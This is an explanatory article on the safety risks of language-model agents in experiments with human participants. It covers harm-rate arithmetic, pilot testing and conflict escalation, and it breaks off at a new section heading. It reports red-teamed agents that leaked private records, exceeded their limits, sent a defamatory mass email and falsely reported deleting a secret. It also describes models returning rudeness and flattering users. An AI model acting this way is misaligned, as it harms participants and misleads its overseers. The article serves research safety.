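# Safety risks of language-model agents in experiments with human participants

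## How language-model agents take part in studies with people

Psychologists, economists, political scientists and management scholars now run experiments in which people talk with a language model, a program that writes text by predicting what is likely to come next. The model is an agent when a researcher gives it a role and instructions, sometimes with a memory or tools, and lets it act in the study without a person writing its replies. An agent can insult, mislead or upset participants. Efforts to prevent this draw on long-standing rules for protecting them and on newer methods for testing language models.

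A session from *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (2026) is fairly typical. Three people discuss in a live text chat how to allocate money to charities, while a language model posts to the same chat as facilitator. One part of the study compared three models in this role. Average satisfaction was 4.3 or 4.4, but ratings of the AI's productivity ranged from 3.1 with Anthropic's Haiku 4.5 to 4.2 with OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, so the choice of model can evidently change how participants experience the same task.

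Such a chat could go badly in several ways. The facilitator might credit one person with another's argument and start a quarrel. It might invent a scandal about one of the charities, which the three participants would believe. It might be rude back to a rude participant, or pressure a hesitant one into giving in. Researchers could not remove such messages beforehand, because the facilitator writes them during the chat.

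In one of the three procedures in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026), a single person debated an AI safety budget with four agents, each playing an invented character, while a fifth agent drafted the group's policy. Before any of the 746 participants joined, the researchers rewrote the agents' prompts to tell them to stay honest and write less. One participant still found that "keeping up with the AI bots" was difficult at first. Participants' preferred budgets changed by an average of 15.4 percentage points over the discussion, compared with 13.9 points in the procedure where an agent spoke on the person's behalf. Every procedure involved an AI, so there was no AI-free comparison, and some of the change may have occurred because people often answer differently when asked the same question twice.

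### The roles, and who reads the agent's words

Social psychologists have long used confederates, people who appear to be ordinary participants but act on the researcher's instructions. Garvey and Blanchard (2025), in *Generative AI as a Research Confederate*, provide a framework and toolkit for prompting a model to play this role. Henning and Camerer (2026), in *Synthetic AI Agents for Experimental Social Science*, see control as the appeal of such agents, since a researcher can hold a participant's counterpart constant and vary one attribute, such as whether it appears as a human or an AI. They add that loosely structured conversation helps hide that the counterpart is not human.

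In most other roles, the agent needs no disguise. It can openly act as a conversation partner, a persuader, or a mediator, as in the charity chat. *Deliberate Lab* (Qian, Tsai and colleagues, 2025), which introduced a Google DeepMind platform for group experiments, reports an interview with an AI safety researcher whose use case was one-to-one debates between a model and each of 1,000 people, to measure how persuasive the model was. An agent can also coach one side in private. An economics student used the same platform to design a bargaining game for 300 people in groups of three, in which each player had an AI assistant that the other two could not see.

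An agent acting as a teammate shares a task with the participant. Yao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Through the Lens of Human-Human Collaboration*, rebuilt Shape Factory, a classic experiment on teams of six, with one person and five agents. Changing the communication channel altered how often participants negotiated and how much they trusted the team. Only 16 people took part, so the result is better evidence of working software than of any particular pattern of trust.

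Becker, de Jong and colleagues (2026), in *Using customized, conversational AI agents in leadership and management research*, put the agent in the role of leader. People had up to seven minutes to write a social media post while chatting with "AI leader Charlie", which would then rate the post to determine their payment, from nothing to 50 cents. Although the amount is small, this design gives the agent real power over the participant, and a curt or unfair remark may hurt more from whoever decides one's pay than from a stranger.

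In the remaining role, an agent stands in for a person as a simulated participant. Some researchers simulate every participant so that nobody can get hurt. *Beyond Inefficiency* (2026) had agents abuse one another to study how abusive behavior slows down debates. According to its ethics statement, a version with people would have meant telling participants to be abusive or exposing them to abuse. The protection disappears when a simulated participant joins a group that includes real people, who encounter it as another speaker in the chat. The four invented characters in the budget debate joined such a group.

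The role alone, then, does not settle how much unread text reaches people. Behrend and Landers (2025), in *Participant Interactions with Artificial Intelligence*, offer a more useful division. They distinguish five uses of a language model in surveys and experiments:

1. research assistant
2. adaptive content creator
3. external resource
4. conversation partner
5. research confederate

A model that helps a researcher draft questionnaire items belongs under the first heading, and the researcher can read and correct every line before recruitment starts. The researcher can't do this with content that adapts to the participant, because the model writes it only after the participant has answered something. A chatbot that participants consult during a task, as they might a search engine, also writes to them directly. The last two uses expose people most, because the agent's words are the experience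 under study and each reply shapes the next turn. Behrend and Landers therefore treat testing before launch and monitoring after it as part of the method, along with writing prompts and choosing a model.

### How an agent produces a reply

An agent generates its reply from text that the participant mostly never sees. The text begins with the system prompt, the standing instructions that set the agent's role and limits, followed by the conversation so far, including the latest message. From this text, the model computes a probability for every word or word fragment that could come next. The software then picks one at random according to those probabilities, a step called sampling, adds it to the text, and repeats the process until the message is complete.

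A setting called temperature controls how adventurous the draw is. If candidate i has score zᵢ and the temperature is T, the probability of choosing it is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

where the sum runs over all the candidates. Suppose there are only three, with scores of 2, 1 and 0. At a temperature of 1 their probabilities are about 67%, 24% and 9%. At 0.5 the weakest candidate falls below 2%, and at 2 it rises to nearly 19%. ResearchChatAI, the tool that Becker and colleagues built for their studies, lets researchers choose any value from 0 to 2. A low setting makes replies more predictable. It cannot make them known in advance, because the participant's own messages form part of the input, and nobody knows what a participant will type.

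Unlike language models, older chatbots drew on a fixed stock of responses that a reviewer could read in full. ELIZA, a 1960s program that imitated a psychotherapist, looked for keywords in what the user wrote and answered from sets of responses linked to those keywords. However, the conversation soon stopped making sense when the user said something unforeseen.

Researchers can still use a modern model's fluent text and have a reviewer vet every line if they generate the text in advance. *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (Kleinert et al., 2026) examines whether people feel close to a partner whose answers come from a language model. According to The Debrief's *AI outperformed humans at emotional connections*, German students spent 15 minutes exchanging personal disclosures by text with a partner whose responses had been written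 beforehand by either people or a model. The responses could be prepared because the exercise follows structured questions. However, a partner with prepared answers cannot react to what the participant has just confided.

When an agent generates its replies live, a reviewer can vet only the prompt in advance. In the charismatic version of Becker and colleagues' study, the prompt told Charlie to use nine verbal techniques, including metaphors and contrasts. The other version told it to be logical and neutral, and gave examples of how to talk and how not to. The 172 participants in the final sample sent Charlie 572 messages, and it generated a new reply each time. Henning and Camerer call such agents "highly controlled" confederates. That description fits the instructions, which are identical for everyone in a condition, but it overstates the control over the replies. In discussing the use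 of agents to classify text, Henning and Camerer themselves relay a caution that output can vary from run to run and depend heavily on how the prompt is phrased.

Human confederates also improvise, and their performance varies from day to day. An agent does not get tired, and the software records everything it writes. But a trained human confederate can notice that a participant has gone quiet or started to cry, and has the authority to stop the conversation. A laboratory also employs only a few confederates, each in one conversation at a time, so a supervisor soon hears about one who behaves badly. The same agent can hold hundreds of conversations in an afternoon, and a fault in its prompt is present in all of them.

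### Deliberate Lab as a worked example

Deliberate Lab, for example, is an open-source website where researchers can build group experiments without programming. An experiment consists of stages, such as a consent page, a survey, a group chat or an election. Participants move through the stages in groups called cohorts. Members of a cohort share a chat and see one another's results, and the researcher can transfer someone to another cohort partway through. Participants often appear under pseudonyms such as "Anonymous Owl".

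Agents take part in studies as mediators or as participants. A mediator belongs to a single stage and can run on an instruction as short as "ensure politeness." An agent participant receives a persona and goes through the stages as a person would. For both roles, the platform builds the prompt from the agent's profile, the researcher's instructions, and selected material from earlier stages, which can include participants' survey answers. A mediator's prompt may therefore contain information about a person that the person did not share in the chat.

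Each new chat message triggers a call to the relevant agents. The platform sends them the full transcript, with the speaker and time marked on every line, because early agents tended to react to old messages and miss recent ones. Those agents also answered nearly everything. Qian and colleagues fixed this by requiring the model to fill in a field, shouldRespond, along with its draft, so that it could choose not to reply. Researchers can add their own fields. The paper's example is a safety agent that scores the severity of what it has read from 1 to 5 and speaks only above a threshold. In such a design, the model's own output determines whether the agent intervenes, so the agent can step in needlessly or fail to step in when it should. *Learning to GUIDE the Group* (2026) also leaves the decision to the model. Its facilitator joins three people in a chat with no fixed turns and steps in when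 it judges fit.

When several agents were ready to speak, Deliberate Lab at first picked one at random. Faster models later began to dominate the conversation, so the developers added a words-per-minute setting that delays each message as if someone were typing it. The delay gives people time to speak, but it also makes an agent seem more like a person, which matters if participants do not know that one is present.

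Few people would have thought to test for some of the faults. Agents assigned names like "Anonymous Bear" sometimes drifted into puns and emojis, and the default prompts now include an instruction to ignore what the names mean. Such behaviour is harmless in a survival game but would not be in a study of bereavement.

The researcher watches a dashboard that shows any participant's screen and a log of the calls to each model. Qian and colleagues say that a single experimenter cannot monitor every group in real time in large experiments, so they built a button that participants can press to ask for help. The researcher can also pause an agent or change its prompt during the session. Pausing stops the agent's next message but cannot undo one that people have already read. If the researcher changes a prompt mid-study, later participants may meet an agent that differs from the one in the approved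 plan.

Deliberate Lab opened to outside researchers in October 2024. Over the next 12 months it recorded 88 experimenter accounts, 597 experiments and 9,195 participant entries. These totals include studies that used no AI, such as an election experiment with 1,000 people, one of the largest on the platform. The only figures on agents cover a shorter period of six months and 222 experiments. Researchers used language models as participants or mediators in 39% of these, with mediators in 60 experiments and agent participants in 28. No participants joined 74% of the 222 experiments, so most were probably trial runs. The number of people who met an agent on the platform in its first year is unknown, and the number who had a bad experience with one is even harder to estimate.

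### Terms from research ethics, and an early warning

Consent is a person's agreement to take part in a study after learning what it involves and what its risks are. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) gives an example suited to agents. Its consent process disclosed that participants might see inaccurate or mildly inappropriate text despite the safeguards, and reminders during the study told them that they could stop at any time and keep what they had earned.

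An ethics board, called an institutional review board (IRB) in the United States, is the committee that must approve research on people. The board reviews the protocol, which is the full written plan of the study. An important question is whether the study poses minimal risk. Under US regulations, this means that the expected harm or discomfort is no greater than in daily life or routine examinations. Debriefing means telling participants after the study what the researchers hid or misstated, and correcting it. An adverse event is harm to a participant during a study, which the researchers may have to record and report.

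In *Can Generative AI improve social science?*, the sociologist Chris Bail (2024) was hopeful about what the technology could do for surveys, online experiments and simulations, and called for open-source infrastructure to support such research. An earlier working-paper version, *Can Generative AI Improve Social Science Research?*, argues that consent appears critical because a model might become abusive or spread misinformation. But telling participants that they are talking to an AI makes the agent less useful as an imitation of a person, and leaves the researcher unsure whether participants are reacting to what it wrote or to AI in general.

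Bail suggests a compromise in which researchers tell participants that they may encounter an AI and then mix agents with real people. Bail's working paper acknowledges that an agent could stir up conflict between the human participants. Bail thinks content filters and rigorous testing of prompts would reduce this danger, but warns researchers not to treat them as fail-safe, because the models are probabilistic and the forms of online abuse keep changing. Bail was writing when GPT-4 was new, and some of what the paper says models cannot do is out of date, but this warning has held up better. A newer model may produce far fewer bad replies, but it still samples its replies randomly, and it does so in response to messages that nobody has seen before.

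Bail also describes a safer design, from an experiment by Lisa Argyle and colleagues in which people who disagreed about gun control discussed it with each other. The model, openly presented as an AI assistant, suggested gentler wordings of a message that one of the two people was about to send. That person could pick one, edit the original or ignore the suggestions, and the model never communicated directly with the other person. A human therefore read every sentence before it reached the opponent, but that human was also a participant and saw whatever the model proposed.

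## How rare harmful replies and actions reach participants

When nobody reads an agent's replies before participants do, the number of harmful ones that get through depends on how often the agent writes them and how many replies the study contains. Let p be the probability that a single reply is harmful. If replies are independent of one another, the chance that all n of them are harmless is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one harmful reply is

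1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose p is 0.001, or one reply in 1,000, and 300 participants receive 20 replies each. About six of the 6,000 replies would be harmful. The chance of at least one harmful reply is 99.8% across the study, but about 2% for any given participant. A researcher can therefore tell each volunteer that a harmful reply is unlikely, but should still plan for several. Even if p were ten times lower, the study would have a 45% chance of producing at least one.

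Turning off random sampling does not make a model's replies fully repeatable. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) reports tests in which models always chose the likeliest next word, yet only 12% to 58% of replies were identical when the same prompts were run again. The safety verdict changed in 1.0% to 4.3% of cases. Replies vary because servers process requests in batches, and the makeup of a batch slightly alters the arithmetic, which can change one word and then the rest of the reply. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) reports that judging a prompt by a single reply misclassifies 7.6% of prompts, and recommends generating at least three. Three replies may show that a model responds inconsistently to a prompt, but they would almost never reveal a failure that occurs once in a thousand replies.

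### What a clean pilot proves

Suppose a pilot, a small trial run before the main study, yields 500 replies and none is harmful. Then p is unlikely to be large, though it may not be zero. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a pilot of this size would have a 5% chance of producing no harmful replies. Solving (1 − p)⁵⁰⁰ = 0.05 gives about 0.006. When no reply is harmful, a shortcut called the rule of three gives the same answer by dividing 3 by the number of replies. If p were 0.006, the full study would contain about 36 harmful replies.

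To bring the bound down to 0.001, the researcher needs about 3,000 replies, none of them harmful, which is half as many replies as in the study itself. An agent needs a p well below 0.001 to pass reliably. Even with a p of 0.0001, it would produce at least one harmful reply in 3,000 about a quarter of the time. The smaller pilot of 500 replies is easy to pass by luck. An agent with a p of 0.001 would produce no harmful replies in that pilot 61% of the time.

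The bound also assumes that someone recognizes every harmful reply in the pilot, and that the pilot messages resemble those in the study. Small differences in wording can greatly change the probability of a harmful reply. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, had a model rephrase 309 harmful requests 25 times each, without trying to trick the models under test. One request asked how to make someone feel inferior because of their gender. The estimated probability of a harmful answer from Microsoft's Phi-4 was about five in a trillion for the original wording and 1.5 in 1,000 for the riskiest paraphrase. Few participants will ask for such advice, but a pilot with polite colleagues may still be a poor guide to how an agent answers strangers.

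### Why replies within a conversation are not independent

Both calculations assume that each reply is independent of the others. But in a conversation, an agent's sarcastic remark becomes part of the input for its next reply, which makes further sarcasm more likely.

In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior*, Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) had a language model play users with psychological vulnerabilities in 810 conversations with nine chatbots. Scores for concerning behavior rose as the conversations went on, most steeply when the simulated user had symptoms of mania or psychosis. Intervening early in the escalation reduced the concerning behavior. The viewpoint article *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* argues that harm can build up over days or weeks even when no single message is overtly unsafe. Few experiments last that long, but the argument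 applies to studies that invite participants back.

If the average p stays at 0.001, the expected number of harmful replies is still six, because averages add up whether or not the replies are independent. But when harmful replies cluster, they tend to reach fewer people. If they always came in threes, about two participants would receive three each. The chance that anyone in the study is affected would fall from 99.8% to about 87%, and each participant's risk would fall from 2% to 0.7%. The basic formula therefore overstates the chance of an incident and understates its likely severity.

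For the pilot, the error is more dangerous. At 20 replies per conversation, 500 replies come from only 25 conversations. Statisticians allow for such clustering with the design effect,

1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of replies per conversation and ρ is the correlation between them. With m = 20 and a modest ρ of 0.1, the design effect is 2.9, so the 500 replies carry roughly as much information as 172 independent ones. The upper bound on p rises from 0.006 to about 0.017, which would allow some 105 harmful replies in the full study.

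Counting conversations is often simpler. If 25 conversations contain no harmful replies or actions, the rate of harmful conversations could still be 11%, which would affect 34 of the 300 participants. To lower that possible rate to 1%, the researcher would need about 300 such conversations, as many as in the study itself.

### Measured rates of harmful replies

The most detailed measurements concern mental-health support, where results vary greatly with who is talking to the agent. Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Simulations*, audited real conversations with Ash, a commercial support agent. Villarreal-Zegarra, Paredes-Gonzales and colleagues (2026), in *Development, system design, safety, and performance metrics of a conversational agent*, had four members of their team play people with depression or anxiety. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* covers simulated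 conversations about suicide risk. Weilnhammer and colleagues used simulated users who tried to draw out unsafe answers.

| Study | Agents | Cases | Raters | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stamatis and colleagues | Ash, with its safeguards | 20,000 real conversations | A language model, then clinicians | Three mentions of self-injury without crisis resources in reply (0.015%) |
| Villarreal-Zegarra and colleagues | GPT-4o and Llama 3.1-8B | 816 replies to role-played users | Four team members | Mean safety score of 4.80 out of 5 for each model; no reply with the lowest score |
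| *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* | Several chatbots | 90 simulated conversations | Three clinicians per conversation | "High potential for harm" in 23.9% of 1,350 ratings |
| Weilnhammer and colleagues | Nine chatbots | 810 simulated conversations | A language model, compared with 27 clinicians | Mean concern, on a scale from 1 to 10, of 1.02 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 3.02 for the next best, GPT-5 |

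The lowest figure, 0.015%, is so small partly because most of the 20,000 conversations probably had nothing to do with self-harm. Clinicians confirmed that a separate safety classifier had missed a mention of suicide or self-injury in 80 conversations, and Ash itself failed to offer crisis resources in three of them. The clinicians read only conversations that a language model had already flagged, so the true number may be higher. Four of the six authors work for Slingshot AI, the company behind Ash.

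In the study by Villarreal-Zegarra and colleagues, each model wrote 408 replies, and none received the lowest safety score. This is encouraging about typical replies but is weak evidence about rare ones. By the rule of three, either model could still write a reply with the lowest score up to 0.7% of the time, or about 44 times in a study with 6,000 replies. The evidence is weaker still if we count conversations instead of replies, because each model held only 24.

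In the simulated conversations about suicide, many of the worst ratings were for something the chatbot left out. Of the 270 ratings of whether it had confirmed the risk, 144 were "high potential for harm" because it had not established whether the user was having suicidal thoughts or was currently unsafe. Researchers who count only insults and bad advice would miss these failures.

Raters also disagree about what is harmful. When two clinicians rated the same exchange for Weilnhammer and colleagues, their scores correlated at only 0.41. The language model's scores correlated with an individual clinician's at 0.49, so it agreed with a clinician no worse than a second clinician did. Any estimate of p therefore depends heavily on how harm is defined and who rates it, and researchers should settle both before they start counting.

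An agent helping people divide money between charities will receive few messages like these, and its p is probably much lower. Still, distress can occur even when researchers have tried to screen it out. *User Experience and Early Clinical Outcomes of a Mental Wellness Chatbot* describes a clinician-supervised pilot that excluded higher-risk users. In that pilot, 8% of participants triggered at least one safety alert, although none needed an urgent phone call. In a 300-person study, 8% would be 24 people.

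### Forecasting rare behavior from small samples

A researcher can get more out of a pilot by feeding each message back to the agent hundreds of times, without any participant reading the results. The share of harmful replies gives an estimate of p for that particular message. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call this the elicitation probability. When each message i has its own probability pᵢ, the chance of at least one harmful reply becomes

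1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

Much of the risk often comes from a few messages that are unusually likely to produce a harmful reply or action, and a small pilot may not include any of them. Jones and colleagues estimate how risky these unseen messages are from the riskiest ones in the sample. They convert each message's probability p of producing a harmful reply or action to a score, −log(−log p), and plot the ten highest scores against the logarithm of the fraction of messages that score at least as high. The points tend to lie near a straight line, which the researchers extend to larger numbers of messages.

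For example, suppose the riskiest 1 in 10 pilot messages have a p of at least 10⁻³, and the riskiest 1 in 100 have at least 10⁻². The size of the exponent falls by a third, from 3 to 2. If the straight line continues, it falls by a third of its current value with each further tenfold step. The riskiest message in 1,000 would then have a p of about 5%, and the riskiest in 10,000 about 13%. An agent that looked safe on 100 messages could therefore have a serious weakness.

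Jones and colleagues used 900 prompts to forecast the worst case among 90,000, and 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. That is good for such a long extrapolation, and going from 500 pilot replies to 6,000 is a much shorter one. But a forecast that is off by a factor of ten could put a 10% risk at 1%. The method also assumes that the pilot and study messages come from the same population. Jones and colleagues tested it mostly on Claude 3 and 3.5 models answering single prompts, so it would need further testing on long conversations.

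Importance sampling is another way to estimate a very small p for one message. Angell and colleagues alter a model's internal activity so that it writes harmful replies more often, then correct for the alteration. If the altered model is 1,000 times as likely as the original to write a particular harmful reply, that reply counts as a thousandth of a reply. They could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples, while ordinary sampling needed 10 to 20 times as many.

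Their tests also show that checking only one reply per request can miss most of the requests a model will sometimes answer harmfully. Meta's Llama 3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when it answered each one once, but gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them when it answered each one 10,000 times.

In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) can estimate probabilities as low as one in a billion by changing the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. So far they have done this only with small models of up to 2.6 billion parameters. Both forms of importance sampling require access to the model's weights, so researchers who use a closed model such as GPT or Claude can't apply them.

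### Agents that can act

A harmful reply affects the people who read it. An agent with tools, such as an email account, can also harm people who never joined the conversation, and its actions may be impossible to undo. For *Agents of Chaos* (2026), Shapira, Wendler and colleagues set up six such agents in February 2026. Four ran on Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model with downloadable weights, and two on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had its own virtual computer, a long-term memory, and access to email, files and a chat server. It could edit its memory and its own instructions. Every agent had an owner, but for two weeks 20 AI researchers interacted with the agents and tried to make them fail.

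Several agents disclosed private information. One gave 124 email records to someone who was not its owner. Another passed on a Social Security number, bank details and medical information from a fictional owner's mailbox. Agents also acted disproportionately. To protect a secret, one disabled its own email program and reported that the secret was gone, although the message was still in the online mailbox. An agent also named six researchers in a public post without their consent. When one of them complained, it made increasingly large concessions until it agreed to leave the chat server and stopped answering other people.

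Some failures spread or continued after the original request. Two agents replied to each other for about an hour, and routine requests left programs running with no set end. Shortly after the two weeks, an agent emailed a defamatory warning about an invented emergency to its whole mailing list, and lab members soon asked about it. In an experiment, a message like that could reach every participant before the researcher knew about it.

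The agents also resisted many attempts to misuse them. They refused to forge the sender of an email, to alter stored email records, and to pass malicious instructions to other agents. One agent warned another about a suspicious request, and the second agreed to be more careful, but Shapira and colleagues found no record of the new policy in its memory, so it may not have lasted. Two agents correctly rejected a message from someone posing as their owner, but they checked the owner's identity through the account that the message said was compromised. That check would fail if the account really were compromised.

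None of this gives a value for p. Shapira and colleagues looked for things that could go wrong and did not try to estimate how often they would. They also ignored the software's security advice by letting many people write to agents with unrestricted control of their computers. A typical experiment would give an agent far less access. However, several researchers tried and failed to pass as an agent's owner before one succeeded, which fits the arithmetic of repeated attempts.

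*BLINDSPOT* (Asif, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2026) estimated how often 13 models took unsafe actions in simulated tasks that averaged 14.7 turns. The rate was 2% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 4% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 58% for Mistral Large 3. Some failures came only after several safe steps, so a short trial could have missed them. Even at 2% per task, the chance of at least one unsafe action in ten independent tasks of this kind would be 18%.

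Long-term memory can also link one participant's session to the next. If an agent stores a false accusation or a private detail from one conversation, the agent may repeat it in many others. The sessions are then no longer independent, and one bad session can affect much of the study. Clearing the memory between participants prevents this, but isn't possible when the experiment requires the agent to remember earlier participants.

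### Changes of model during a study

Any estimate of p applies only to a particular model and prompt. A provider may update a model during a study without changing its name, and the new version can be more dangerous. Stamatis and colleagues gave the same prompts about suicide and self-harm to three successive OpenAI models. GPT-5 gave harmful replies 12% of the time, GPT-5.1 44% and GPT-5.2 29%. Weilnhammer and colleagues found that newer versions were generally safer than older ones from the same company, but xAI's Grok was an exception.

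If p rose halfway through the 300-person study by the same factor as it did between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, the expected number of harmful replies would rise from six to 14, and researchers would have had no warning from the pilot. Participants in the second half would also have interacted with a different agent, which could distort the study's findings.

Changes to the software around a model can matter too. In *Agents of Chaos*, an upgrade on February 10 fixed a fault that had often stopped the agents' scheduled tasks from running. Until then, most of their supposedly autonomous actions had involved some human help, such as restarting a failed task. The upgrade made the agents more reliable, but it also gave people fewer chances to notice what the agents were doing.

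Researchers often report too little to trace such changes. Villarreal-Zegarra and colleagues cite a review in which 136 of 137 studies used closed models without identifying the exact version. Where a provider offers dated versions, researchers can request one by its full name and save that name with every reply. They can also rerun a fixed set of test messages during the study, but this will detect only large changes. If p rises from 0.001 to 0.0037, the average number of harmful replies in a test of 500 messages rises from 0.5 to 1.8, and a difference that small could easily be due to chance.

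## How conflict with an agent escalates

Escalation is a rise in hostility over successive turns as each side responds to the other. In a quarrel with an agent, the participant's anger and the agent's earlier remarks both shape the agent's next reply, which the participant then reacts to.

In *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, Hale and Gratch (2026) asked 164 people to play an online seller whose customer wanted a refund for a basketball jersey. OpenAI's GPT-4o always played the customer. In the scenario, the customer had bought the jersey for a sick nephew and believed it was the wrong one, and the two had already attacked each other in reviews.

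In one session, the agent, acting as the customer, demanded a partial refund, an apology and the removal of the seller's review. The seller offered a full refund for the return of the jersey, but accused the agent of dishonesty and wanted an apology too. The agent agreed to return the jersey, then added that apologizing "isn't on the table unless you admit your mistake." The seller replied, "I don't negotiate with customers like this," and the agent walked away. A human mediator in the chat could not get the two sides to agree.

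The two sides had just agreed on the refund, the customer's main demand. But the agent's system prompt had given it a grievance and a list of priorities, with 57 of 100 points for a refund, 13 for receiving an apology and none for avoiding conflict. The conversation history also contained an accusation from the seller. People often answer one accusation with another, so the agent was likely to do the same. When it did, the seller reacted to the accusation and ignored the agent's concession.

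Tantucci and Culpeper (2026), in *Can ChatGPT reciprocate impoliteness?*, examined the effect of conversation history more directly. They gave ChatGPT five real arguments over parking spaces, one turn at a time, recording each reply. As the rudeness continued, ChatGPT increasingly returned it, despite its training to stay polite. It often implied insults rather than stating them openly, as people do with sarcasm. Implied insults are not necessarily milder, as the paper cites a small earlier study in which people tended to judge unconventional rudeness more harshly.

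The people in those recordings could not react to ChatGPT, so the experiment covers only the agent's side of the exchange. The result may also depend on the material. Tantucci and Culpeper cite work by Quan and Chen (2025) in which ChatGPT answered artificially rude prompts by becoming less engaged, without being clearly rude itself.

The best evidence on how the human side behaves comes from disputes between people. In *KODIS*, Hale, Rakshit and colleagues (2025) collected thousands of disputes between customers and sellers over the same jersey, from 4,061 participants. When someone walked away, the seller had typically returned the customer's anger, and the customer had then become angrier. When the two sides reached agreement, the seller had not returned the anger and the customer had calmed down. This is a correlation, and some sellers may have had more difficult customers. But angry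 messages probably made the experience unpleasant, since the emotions in the text predicted almost half of the variation in how participants felt about the process and their partner.

### A simple model

As an illustration, suppose that each side multiplies the hostility it receives by a fixed factor. Let aₜ be the hostility of the agent's message in round t, on a scale where 0 is neutral. If the human factor is f and the agent factor is g, the participant answers with a hostility of f × aₜ, and the agent's next message has a hostility of

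aₜ₊₁ = f × g × aₜ

Hostility fades if the product of the two factors is below 1 and grows if it is above 1. The numbers in this table are invented.

| Human factor | Agent factor | Product | Hostility of the agent's first three messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.8 | 0.88 | 2, 1.76, 1.55 |
| 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.32 | 2, 2.64, 3.48 |
| 1.4 | 0.8 | 1.12 | 2, 2.24, 2.51 |

The participant is the same in the first two rows and slightly amplifies hostility, so the agent alone determines whether the quarrel dies down. With an agent factor of 1.2, hostility would be 16 times as high after ten more rounds, although in practice people would leave or reach a limit on how hostile they could be before then.

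In the last row, the calmer agent is paired with a touchier participant, and hostility grows again. People do differ in how they react to slights. According to the theory behind KODIS, people in some cultures tend to shrug off a slight, while others respond with open anger or stop showing emotion. An agent that calms the average participant could therefore still anger a few.

A participant can be harmed even when the human factor is low. Someone talking to an agent that decides their pay, like the AI leader Charlie in the study by Becker and colleagues, has good reason to hide their reaction to an insult. They could leave upset even though the transcript shows no escalation.

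Researchers can measure something close to these factors in a pilot. Kwon, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Truly Embody Human Personality?*, classify each turn in a dispute as competitive if it contains a threat or an appeal to rights and rules. Their escalation ratio is the share of the other side's non-competitive turns that a speaker answers competitively. Their de-escalation ratio is the share of the other side's competitive turns that the speaker answers non-competitively. An average toxicity score would not distinguish an agent that starts fights (a high escalation ratio) from one that fails to end them (a low de-escalation ratio).

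### How people behave with agents

Of the available studies, Hale and Gratch's experiment with an angry customer comes closest to testing a provocative agent. Without a mediator, 32 of 59 disputes (54%) ended with someone walking away, compared with only about 18% of disputes between people in KODIS. Money does not explain the difference, because participants who walked away in KODIS still received a small bonus, while those in Hale and Gratch's newer study received none.

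The agent could have caused the extra failures without being especially hostile. GPT-4o may have bargained stubbornly, and it could walk away too. The newer study also recruited only people living in the United States. Still, an agent with roughly the same instructions as a human customer seems to have made the dispute much harder to resolve, and a researcher would want to know that before recruiting hundreds of people.

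People may also treat an agent differently because it is an AI. *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* (Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 2,905 people played five standard economic games. ChatGPT sometimes made the decision for the other player, a real person who received the resulting payoff. When participants knew this, 62% trusted the other player with their money, compared with 74% when a human decided. In the prisoner's dilemma, where each player gains by betraying the other, cooperation fell from 56% to 49%.

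When participants did not know whether a person or ChatGPT had made the decision, they behaved about as well as they did toward people. The games involved no conversation or rudeness, so they provide little evidence of how a quarrel develops. The results suggest that people are initially slightly less generous toward a known AI. Participants' tendency to repay kindness or unkindness was almost the same in both cases. In the model, the opening level of hostility may therefore be higher while the human factor stays the same.

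A debate with an agent need not become hostile. *Testing the limits of large language models in debating humans* (Flamino, Modi and colleagues, 2025) describes 37 games in which six players argued in pairs about which diet best combines nutrition with concern for the climate. Some games had only human players, some had only agents, and 17 had both. In 134 completed conversations between a person and an agent, the agent changed its opinion after 43 and the person after 4. An opponent that concedes this often gives people little to fight about. However, the study measured opinions, confidence and productivity, so its main results would not show whether a conversation was unpleasant.

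Real hostility is harder for an agent to handle. Bär, Maarouf and Feuerriegel (2024), in *Generative AI may backfire for counterspeech*, studied 2,664 users of the social network X who had posted hateful messages. Users received a stock reply, a reply that Meta's Llama 3 had tailored to their post, or, in the control group, no reply. Both kinds of reply either appealed to empathy or warned of consequences. Stock warnings reduced hate speech over the following two weeks, but the tailored replies did not and may have made it worse.

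Bär and colleagues suggest that users may recognize tailored messages as AI-written or find them intrusive. Each user got only one reply, so the experiment shows a first reaction rather than escalation, but it measured what users posted afterward. *Contextualized Counterspeech Can Be More Persuasive Than Generic Counterspeech* (2026) reaches a more favorable conclusion about tailored replies, based on how persuasive people said the replies seemed. A reader with no stake in the argument can find a reply persuasive even if it annoys the person it criticizes.

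An agent can also worsen a conflict by flattering one side. Semafor's *AI flattery makes you meaner, study finds* (2026) reports that people who interacted with a flattering chatbot were less likely to apologize or make amends. The research included more than 2,400 participants, according to Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships*. Some of them read about a personal conflict and then saw either a flattering AI response or a critical but polite one. This matters for studies in which agents coach people privately, such as the bargaining game on Deliberate Lab in which each player had an AI assistant. Flattery from such assistants could make players more stubborn with one another, even if the assistants were never rude.

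### What agents do to one another

Studies among agents alone show what a model might write, but cannot show how a participant would feel or respond.

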